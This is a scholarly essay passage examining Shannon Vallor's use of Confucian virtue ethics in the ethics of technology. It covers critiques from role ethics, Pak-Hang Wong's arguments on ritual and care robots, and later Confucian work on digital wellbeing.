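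This is a reasonable justification for stopping at three traditions, but it made the test easy, because Vallor picked traditions that already resemble each other on the main point. A tradition in which people are good chiefly because they obey a revealed law would be a harder case. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025), a paper on technology design that cites Vallor's book as a forerunner, extends the approach somewhat by using Catholic Social Teaching as its virtue tradition. But Catholic moral thought owes a great deal to Aristotle through Aquinas, so this success does not show how widely the approach applies.

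Howard proposed that Vallor work out the civic virtues, the ones that communities of makers, sellers, users and regulators need to function well. His example was "Socratism", the habit of regularly questioning a community's aims and how it pursues them. Vallor welcomed the proposal and said she had already begun to sketch a book on these virtues. She added a virtue of mediation, the skill of mending conflicts between other people. Howard also hoped that global discussion would create new communities with new common ground. Vallor shared this hope but wanted local ways of life to survive. She compared her ideal to the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose members share civic virtues but keep their own cultures.

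Vallor was unsure whether an organisation can have virtues of its own. A company may reliably act with courage, but most virtue traditions also require the right feelings and motives, and a company probably doesn't feel anything. The Confucians could have helped her more than Aristotle, because ritual belongs to a group in a way that feelings do not. A hospital, for example, can have a settled way of telling families bad news, which new doctors learn and which outlasts everyone who works there. Kongzi thought that a people led by virtue and ritual would develop a sense of shame and keep themselves in order (*Analects* 2.3). Vallor's reply mentions ritual only in connection with personal habits.

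### Trust, exemplars and money

In his 2017 review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Benjamin Huff mostly admires the book but questions whether a global virtue ethic is possible. He argues that people can sustain a standard of virtue only if they recognise the same exemplars, which requires a community whose members trust each other. Huff thinks industrialisation and new means of transport and communication had been breaking up such communities for generations before the internet. He adds that Christians, Muslims, liberal democrats and Marxists have all tried to unite the world around shared moral principles, and none has succeeded. He does consider a shared vocabulary for discussing virtue achievable, and thinks different cultures could use it to improve their own practices.

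Vallor asks for less than Huff's objection assumes, since she never expected the traditions to agree on the best life. But she does rely on exemplars, and the objection applies fully to them. Kongzi was more hopeful about exemplars. When he spoke of going to live among the Nine Yi, peoples he regarded as uncivilised, someone asked how he would put up with their crudeness. He answered that if a *junzi* lived there, there would be no crudeness (*Analects* 9.14). On this view, a good person can win trust where none existed. But Kongzi did not go, so he never tested this, and a *junzi* can win the trust of neighbours who see him every day more easily than that of strangers who know him from a screen.

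Williams's complaint is about power. He argues that Vallor's plan leaves out the people who would resist it because a more thoughtful approach to technology would interfere with how they make money. He guesses that she is writing for ethicists who will persuade policy-makers and entrepreneurs. Those ethicists would need far more authority than they have, and society would need political mechanisms for carrying out their advice.

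This is a serious gap, and Howard's civic virtues fill only part of it, because even a regulator with excellent character needs a law to enforce. The Confucians don't offer an easy remedy either. The *Mengzi* opens with a king who asks how Mengzi will profit his state, and Mengzi tells him to talk about *ren* and righteousness instead (1A1). Mengzi argued this way with several rulers, but he had no power to make them follow his advice.

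### Virtues or roles

Vallor's comparison assumes that Confucian ethics is a kind of virtue ethics, which several specialists deny. Neither Huff nor Williams presses this point against her, and it is not among the objections she answers in her reply. Sim (2023) records that some specialists say Kongzi cannot have held a virtue ethics because he knew of no rival theories for it to compete with. Others say that he never fully separates virtues from the rules of ritual, or from duties.

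Rosemont and Ames (2016), in *Confucian Role Ethics*, go further, arguing that the early Confucians had no notion of an individual who exists, and has virtues, apart from her relationships. They see a person as the sum of the roles she lives, such as daughter, teacher and neighbour, each with its own standard by which she can be good or bad at it. On this reading, *ren* is a kind of virtuosity in relationships. They compare it to a string quartet, whose music is distinct from what any one player contributes.

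They also think that roles are easier to recognise than virtues. When we see a man do something dangerous, we may not know whether he is brave, foolhardy or not thinking, but we are never in doubt about who our mother is. But a daughter who knows who her mother is may still have no idea what to do when her mother refuses to leave a house where she keeps falling, so this proves less than they suggest.

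Rosemont and Ames also complain that scholars who compare Kongzi with Aristotle keep finding that Kongzi lacks something, but hardly ever remark that Aristotle lacks the sage or a proper interest in ritual. Vallor does better, as she faults Aristotle on the family and is ready to fault him on extending concern. But her general outline of a virtue ethic, with its highest good and cultivated states of character, is Greek, and she fills it in with Confucian ideas.

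If role ethics is correct, much of the book would need revising. Vallor makes the understanding of relationships one of seven elements of self-cultivation. For Rosemont and Ames it would have to come first, because they think there is no self to cultivate apart from relationships. Her descriptions of the twelve virtues would also need rewriting, since they don't specify the roles of the people who have them.

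The texts contain good evidence against so strong a view. Tim Connolly surveys the debate in *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* and notes that the *Analects* distinguishes self from others and often recommends self-examination. Defenders of the virtue reading also cite the remark about the Nine Yi, which suggests that a *junzi* takes his good character with him to a place where he has no established role. On the other side, Connolly reports Chen Lai's observation that a Chinese term for virtuous conduct appears in the *Analects*, the *Mengzi* and the *Xunzi*, but a term for virtuous character appears in none of them. This absence is suggestive, though people can have an idea without a fixed word for it.

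Cokelet (2016), in *Confucianism, Buddhism, and Virtue Ethics*, sides with the critics of role ethics. He argues that Confucians regularly judge people's motives, and their characters across different roles, so they must think a person is more than those roles. He also warns that a tradition's interest in virtue and self-cultivation does not show that it is closer to Aristotle than to Kant, because Kantians and consequentialists have accounts of virtue too. This is awkward for Vallor, who groups her three traditions together largely because of that interest.

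Tiwald (2010), in *Confucianism and Virtue Ethics*, offers a defence that Vallor could use against Rosemont and Ames. He thinks their criticism mainly concerns Aristotelian theories, which are only one kind of virtue ethics. He also distinguishes two meanings of the term. In the usual one, virtue explains why right acts are right. In the other, virtue ethics is a way of doing ethics that studies good character and its cultivation first, whatever makes acts right. Tiwald expects most scholars of Chinese thought to accept that the Confucians did ethics in this second way. That would be enough for Vallor's programme of moral training but not for her case against Kant and Mill, because a Kantian could adopt the same training and remain a Kantian.

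Ramsey (2013), in *The Role Dilemma in Early Confucianism*, argues that one way of grounding role ethics, which he calls internalism, implies relativism and condones oppressive institutions. If the standards for being a good wife come only from how a society defines the role, nobody can use them to show that the role is unjust. Vallor wants to discard whatever is morally wrong in a tradition, so she has a reason to resist a pure ethics of roles. She can do so without settling whether there is a self behind the roles, because her answer to McRae applies here too. She only needs to believe that practice changes people, and Rosemont and Ames agree that someone can become a better daughter.

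Vallor adapts MacIntyre's account of shared practices in the book, but MacIntyre had doubted that the two traditions could be compared in this way. In 1991 he argued that Aristotelians and Confucians have no common standards for judging each other's claims. Connolly quotes a reply from Ames and his collaborator David Hall, who say that traditions can intersect and overlap "at a practical, concrete level" even without such standards. Ames, a leading defender of role ethics, therefore allows practical comparisons, but Vallor's comparison relies mostly on abstract ideas.

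Connolly suggests that the two readings could correct each other, with virtues defined partly by role. The *Analects* already connects trustworthiness with friends and dutifulness with ministers. Vallor's account of honesty would gain some content if she also tied it to roles. An engineer who discovers a fault in a care robot owes the hospital a prompt and full report. If a mother with dementia asks every evening when her dead husband will be home, her daughter may owe her a gentler answer than telling her again that he has died.

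## Confucian philosophers on ritual and machines, 2019 to 2026

Vallor edited *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Technology*, which includes a chapter criticising her own book. In a manuscript of the chapter, Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher then at the University of Hamburg, argued that recent attempts to bring Confucian values into the ethics of technology had paid too little attention to *li*, or ritual. His two examples were his own 2012 article and *Technology and the Virtues*. He revised the manuscript substantially before it appeared as *Why Confucianism Matters for the Ethics of Technology* (2022).

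### The charge of neglecting ritual

Wong's criticism is right about his own earlier account, *Dao, Harmony, and Personhood*, which he built on the three concepts in its title. It is less obviously fair to Vallor. In his 2017 review, Huff called her accounts of the three traditions "quite representative". In her reply to her critics, Vallor mentions ritual alongside habit as essential to cultivating virtue. She also relies on ritual's aesthetic side to help people make their rituals "even more dynamic and responsive".

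Still, Vallor does not list ritual separately among her seven elements of self-cultivation, but includes it under moral habituation. Her argument about care robots depends on whether people will go on practising care, and she could make it without mentioning rituals such as bowing, knocking or saying good night. Wong wants ritual to supply the standard for judging the robot, and for that purpose Vallor did leave most of it unused.

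Wong anticipates a defence of Vallor, granting that approaches inspired by Aristotelian virtue ethics, among which he counts hers, do consider personal relationships. He thus cites her book once as an attempt to use Confucian values and once as broadly Aristotelian, which suggests he might share McRae's doubt about how much the Confucians add to it. He answers the defence with the philosopher Joel Kupperman's view that Aristotelians say little about the manner in which people treat each other and regard moral decisions as a game for one player. The first criticism fits Vallor better than the second, which does not apply to her because she makes understanding one's relationships part of good character.

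### What ritual does

Kupperman calls mainstream moral philosophy "big moment ethics" because it concentrates on rare, high-stakes choices, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and leaves people free to do as they like in the rest of life. He recommends the Confucians because they care about ordinary conduct and how people carry it out. A child who mumbles "thank you" after being reminded has said the right words, but his manner shows that something is missing.

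Wong concludes that ethicists should ask how people treat each other through technology, as well as what they use it for. Confucians look to ritual for guidance on this. Book 10 of the *Analects* describes Kongzi hurrying forward to receive a guest with his robes in perfect order, and refusing to sit until his mat was straight. Wong finds that such rules of conduct serve three functions.

Ritual's communicative function is to make conduct intelligible. The philosopher Chenyang Li compares ritual to a grammar, which people must share before they can understand each other. Wong imagines two communities, one where people who need help ask for it and one where they don't. Someone from the first could live next door to someone from the second, wish her well, and still fail to help her because she never asked.

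Ritual also trains people's feelings. Xunzi wrote that it "cuts off what is too long and extends what is too short", meaning that it restrains excessive desires and strengthens weak moral feelings. This training takes physical practice. Wong compares it to tennis, which nobody learns from the rules alone, and he thinks the need for practice explains why the instructions in the *Analects* are so detailed.

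The aesthetic function of ritual is to make people more agreeable to each other. Wong draws on the philosopher Amy Olberding, who argues that graceful conduct softens the dislike people can feel before they have had time to think. Vallor wants the aesthetic side of ritual to keep it from becoming mechanical, while Wong values it for reducing friction between people. He extends this point to the look and feel of machines.

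### Care by sensor and by robot

Wong's main example is a study by Ike Kamphof of carers who use motion sensors to look after old people at home. The carers managed to respect their clients' privacy by using the sensors in different ways and working out with the clients what privacy would mean. Wong approves, but he thinks Kamphof left out the community. He would also ask how people there normally show care, and whether the clients recognise the new way of keeping watch as care.

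Suppose a sensor shows that an old man was up at three in the morning. One nurse phones to tell him so and asks why. Another phones at the hour when a neighbour would have knocked, and asks how he slept. Both nurses have the same data and may catch an infection early. If people in his village look in on each other every morning, the second nurse has extended a custom he knows, while the first has probably made him feel inspected. In a place with blunter manners, he might find the second nurse evasive.

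Wong supports this approach with two passages from the *Analects*. Kongzi complains about sons who feed their parents without respect (2.7) and says that the difficult part of filial duty is the demeanour (2.8). A sensor that keeps an old man safe does something necessary, as the sons did by feeding their parents, but this does not settle whether he is treated with respect.

Wong applies the same test to robots. Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley had argued that a robot needs no mental states to take part in a caring relationship, because the relationship depends on expressive behaviour such as gestures, movements and speech. They pointed out that human carers under stress sometimes have to feign concern too. Wong agrees, provided that the robot's manner matches how carers in their community ought to treat the people they look after, and that those people see it as care.

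Vallor pays more attention to the effects on carers. A robot with perfect manners could pass Wong's test and still do the harm she fears, by leaving a son no occasion to learn how to care.

*Analects* 2.7 supports her position better than Wong's. Kongzi complains there that sons lack respect, not that they serve the food clumsily, and manner matters because it shows whether the respect is there. Wong himself writes that people's actions reveal their attitudes, but a robot's gentle voice reveals no attitude of its own. It may show that the family or the designers took care, which is worth something. But Kongzi was strict about absence, saying that if he did not take part in a sacrifice himself, it was as if he had not sacrificed (3.12).

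### From deskilling to ritualized machines

Wong (2019), in *Rituals and Machines*, responds to Vallor's argument about moral deskilling. He begins with the worry that children who give orders to voice assistants such as Alexa will become rude, since the assistant obeys however they speak. He accepts that deskilling is a real danger but finds Vallor's account of how people acquire moral skills "underexplored". He discusses her article on deskilling and does not cite her 2016 book, where she says much more about this in her account of the seven elements.

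To fill the gap, Wong uses three paradigms of acquiring virtue that the philosopher Nancy Snow distinguished. In the "folk" paradigm, virtue is a by-product of doing something else well. A teacher who wants to be good at her job prepares her classes and grades fairly, and so becomes conscientious and fair without aiming to. Wong thinks this fails once a machine does the job better, because people then have no reason to become good at it. He thinks it would look "luddite and ad hoc" to reply that the role is valuable in itself.

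Wong places Vallor in the skill-and-expertise paradigm, in which people work at virtue deliberately, much as chess players work at chess, and can explain to a beginner what they are doing and why. He thinks this paradigm explains well why deskilling is bad, since it stunts people morally and no gain in efficiency makes up for that. But he objects that it leaves the problem to individual users and designers, as if they could choose freely and always knew best. This objection is hard on Vallor, because her article on deskilling already pointed to market and cultural forces, and in 2017 she wrote that individual self-cultivation would not be enough.

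Snow describes the Confucian paradigm as "structured immersion into a way of life". People grow up among rituals and learn to fit their conduct and feelings to them. The standard is public, so others can see whether someone meets it. Wong concludes that deskilling is a breakdown in a community's rituals. If robots lead people to neglect the gestures they once used to show care, those gestures lose their meaning for everyone, including people who never bought a robot.

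Wong raises the objection that he and Vallor recommend the same thing in practice, robots that help carers without replacing them. He replies that his view is more holistic. An example separates the two positions more clearly. Suppose a man leaves his mother to a robot and volunteers at a hospice, where he becomes an excellent carer. He has kept his moral skills, but by Wong's standard something has still gone wrong, because it was for him, as her son, to visit and tend her. Vallor could agree by appealing to relational understanding, but she would then be relying on her Confucian material rather than on her argument from skill.

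The same case is a problem for Wong, because if the son should keep visiting even when the robot is better company, then his role is valuable in itself, and Wong would not let defenders of the folk paradigm give that reply. The reply works better for sons than for teachers, because nobody can replace a son by doing his job more efficiently. But Wong also wants to protect the work of nurses and other paid carers, and a machine might well do some of their jobs better.

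For practical guidance he borrows three rules for robots from the philosopher JeeLoo Liu. A robot must first of all fulfil its assigned role. If it has other options, it should not do what people would most dislike. Within those limits, it must help people who are trying to improve morally, and it must refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them.

Wong uses ritual to specify what the rules about roles and moral improvement require. A community's rituals of care show which roles belong to human beings, and robots should not take over those roles. The rituals also help people become better, so robots should help people perform them. A robot might lift a woman out of bed and remind her son that it is her birthday, but it should not sit with her in his place. This is stricter than the handbook chapter, which accepts robotic care if it follows local manners and the recipient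 sees it as care. The two views could be compatible if robots did only tasks outside the central rituals, but Wong does not say which rituals are central.

He also wants to "ritualize" machines, that is, to design them so that they make people more attentive to good manners. One of his examples, from the designer Kristina Niedderer, is a mobile phone that shouts back at anyone who talks too loudly on it in public. He admits a risk of paternalism. Such devices may also teach little. A child who says "please" because a smart speaker will not play music otherwise has learned how to operate the speaker, but may be no more polite to other people.

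### Whose rituals, and how they change

At the end of the handbook chapter, Wong leaves open why ritual should bind people who are not Confucians and how ritual can change.

His own examples suggest an answer to the first. He usually speaks of the conventions and manners of a particular community, so the designers of a care robot for Rotterdam would presumably study Dutch manners. They would not have to become Confucians, but the only Confucian idea left would be that manners matter morally. The designers would also need some way to criticise those manners. Otherwise, in a community that expects daughters-in-law to do the nursing, the robot would send the reminders to the daughter-in-law.

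Bay (2021), in *Four challenges to Confucian virtue ethics in technology*, raises a similar worry about recent Confucian work on technology in general. Bay warns that applying this work could strengthen hierarchies, widen inequities, and make technology companies even more overconfident about what they know. Bay wants these challenges answered before anyone bases guidelines or regulations on Confucian ethics, but does not reject it.

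*Rituals and Machines* concedes that new technology may leave a community's rituals inapplicable. Wong replies that people have updated rituals before, and that a change radical enough to make ritual unworkable would disrupt other moral standards too. He calls these answers "far from satisfactory". The second would be of little use to Vallor, who chose virtue ethics because she expected it to handle unforeseen change better than rival theories.

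His point about updating is more promising. Kongzi accepted the silk cap, which changed only the material, but rejected the bow, which changed what the gesture expressed. By this test, a family could send a wedding invitation by text message if it still showed the guests that they were wanted. But someone has to judge what a gesture expresses, and grandparents and grandchildren often disagree.

### Later Confucian work on technology

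Wang and Wong's *Harmonious Technology* collects several Confucian approaches. One chapter discusses the self-cultivation of engineers, and another treats *ren* as the foundation of an ethics of technology. Other philosophers have started from wellbeing, and the views they say they are criticizing are mostly not Vallor's.

Dennis and Ziliotti (2022), in *Living Well Together Online*, argue that individualised theories of digital wellbeing solve only part of the problem. Such theories can help a person regulate her own time online, but they do not explain how social media connect her with other people. Dennis and Ziliotti draw on the Confucians for the view that nobody flourishes alone, and for practical suggestions about cultivating roles. They do not mention Vallor in their abstract, and their criticism would apply to her only in part, because she had drawn on the Confucians for much the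 same reason.

Sta. Maria continued in this direction in his dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Confucian Philosophy for the Digital Good Life* (2025). Ziliotti was one of his supervisors and Wong sat on his committee. Sta. Maria argues against theories that define wellbeing as pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods, because they focus on the individual. He takes his framework from the *Great Learning*, a Confucian classic, rather than from Vallor, and follows it in studying one digital problem each for the self, personal relationships, politics and the world.

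Sta. Maria's example for personal relationships is *League of Legends*, an online game notorious for abusive players. The game ranks players individually but has them compete in teams that change every match. Players are likely to see their teammates as temporary means to a higher rank, and to treat them accordingly. He recommends features that encourage respect and sympathetic understanding. Vallor could welcome such features as an example of technology that encourages better habits. The game also shows how hard it is to form habits of courtesy among people who will probably never meet again.

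*Images, Moral Feelings, and Rites* (2025), an article in the journal *Dao*, criticises most philosophers who bring other traditions to technology for applying a tradition's values to it without asking how the tradition itself understood the relation between people and things. The abstract names nobody, but the description fits Vallor's book fairly well, and Wong's earlier work too. The article revives three early Confucian ideas: making implements on the model of images, evoking moral feelings through things, and embedding ritual in implements.

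The last idea has a source in the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle. A man who had done the state of Wei a great service declined a gift of land and asked instead to use bells and horse ornaments reserved for feudal lords, and the ruler agreed. Kongzi thought it would have been better to give him more towns, because implements hold ritual within them. If he was right, people can learn their rank from a device before anyone sets out to ritualize it. Vallor also believes that designs shape habits, but the story gives her a Confucian reason to examine the object as well as its user's character.

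*Ritual Technologies and the Confucian Self* goes further and treats ritual itself as a technology. It uses Michel Foucault's idea of discipline, in which training the body helps produce a certain kind of person. This makes Wong's worry about paternalism more pressing, since a company that ritualized its machines would help decide what kind of people its customers became.

### Vallor's later writing

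Vallor's next book, *The AI Mirror* (2024), returns to virtue. Graeff (2025), in *The AI Mirror Book Review*, singles out the sixth chapter, where Vallor revisits her 2016 arguments and renews her call for technomoral virtue. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, describes the book as turning attention from whether machines are agents to how human beings form themselves. Self-formation is close to Confucian self-cultivation, but Aristotle and the Buddhists cared about it too, so its place in the new book does not show that Vallor still relies on specifically Confucian ideas.

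Confucian ethics has a clearer place in Vallor's handbook chapter *Virtues in the digital age* (2023), which lists it among the virtue traditions that scholars of digital ethics have used. The chapter is mainly about the conflict between liberal and communitarian ideals in global digital culture. Liberals want digital practices to let individuals determine their own characters, while communitarians want those practices to sustain a shared life of harmony and unity. Harmony is also one of the concepts on which Wong built his first Confucian account, although a communitarian need not be a Confucian. In 2016 Vallor hoped that a loose pluralism would let people with different ideas of the good life cooperate. In the 2023 chapter she treats the conflict between liberals and communitarians as an acute challenge to virtue ethics and asks whether anyone can overcome it.

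### Whether *ren* can be transplanted

*Why I Think A Confucian And Aristotelian Turn Is Impossible*, an essay in the online philosophy magazine *3:16*, rejects attempts to revive *ren* in modern societies. It does not discuss Vallor, but its argument is relevant to anyone who borrows Confucian virtues.

The essay starts from the philosopher Kit Fine's work on essence, or what makes a thing the thing it is. Early Confucian *ren* depended on family hierarchy, the authority of teachers, and ritual between people in unequal roles, and according to the essay, these were part of what made it *ren*. On this view, anyone who removes them and keeps only a general kindness has replaced *ren* with another virtue of the same name.

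The essay then uses Timothy Williamson's distinction between what exists as a possibility and what is concrete in a particular world. People can still describe and praise *ren*, but they cannot make it real without the institutions that formed it. The essay's main example is China, where the state promotes Confucian language while measuring trustworthiness with data and sanctions. A man who repays a debt because he fears a bad record does what a trustworthy man would do, but for a different reason. Modern admirers must therefore either accept the old hierarchies or admit that they have invented something new.

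Some recent scholarship supports part of this. Chan (2026), in *Confucius, Ritual, and Shared Moral Agency*, defends Herbert Fingarette's view that Confucian ethics rests mainly on patterns of ritual interaction rather than on inward deliberation. If so, *ren* may well be inseparable from ritual, but that does not mean the ritual must be hierarchical. Tan (2024), in *Confucian propriety without inequality*, uses Daoist ideas of harmony to reinterpret *li* for a multicultural world. The essay's author would presumably call the result a new virtue.

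But the Confucians had already done something similar when they used *ren* and *junzi*, once aristocratic terms, for a goodness that did not depend on birth. If a virtue becomes a different one whenever its social basis changes, then the *ren* of the *Analects* had already replaced an earlier virtue. Mengzi's example of the child at the well also counts against tying *ren* too closely to rank, since people feel the alarm he calls the beginning of *ren* before they know whose child it is.

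Vallor does not need to refute this argument, because she claims only resonance between traditions and does not present any of her technomoral virtues as *ren*. The essay allows that people can develop analogues of the old virtues, and it recommends new ethical forms for digital, global and pluralistic societies. Vallor, who wrote in 2017 that people would need to develop new guidance on how to practise virtue, could accept that recommendation and continue her project.

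The reply weakens one of Vallor's reasons for turning to the ancient schools, which was that they had tried out their methods for forming character. The Confucians tried theirs in families and schools where sons deferred to fathers and pupils to teachers. If technomoral care only resembles *ren*, their success is weaker evidence that the same practices will work among people who regard each other as equals. She would need evidence from people who have tried them as equals.
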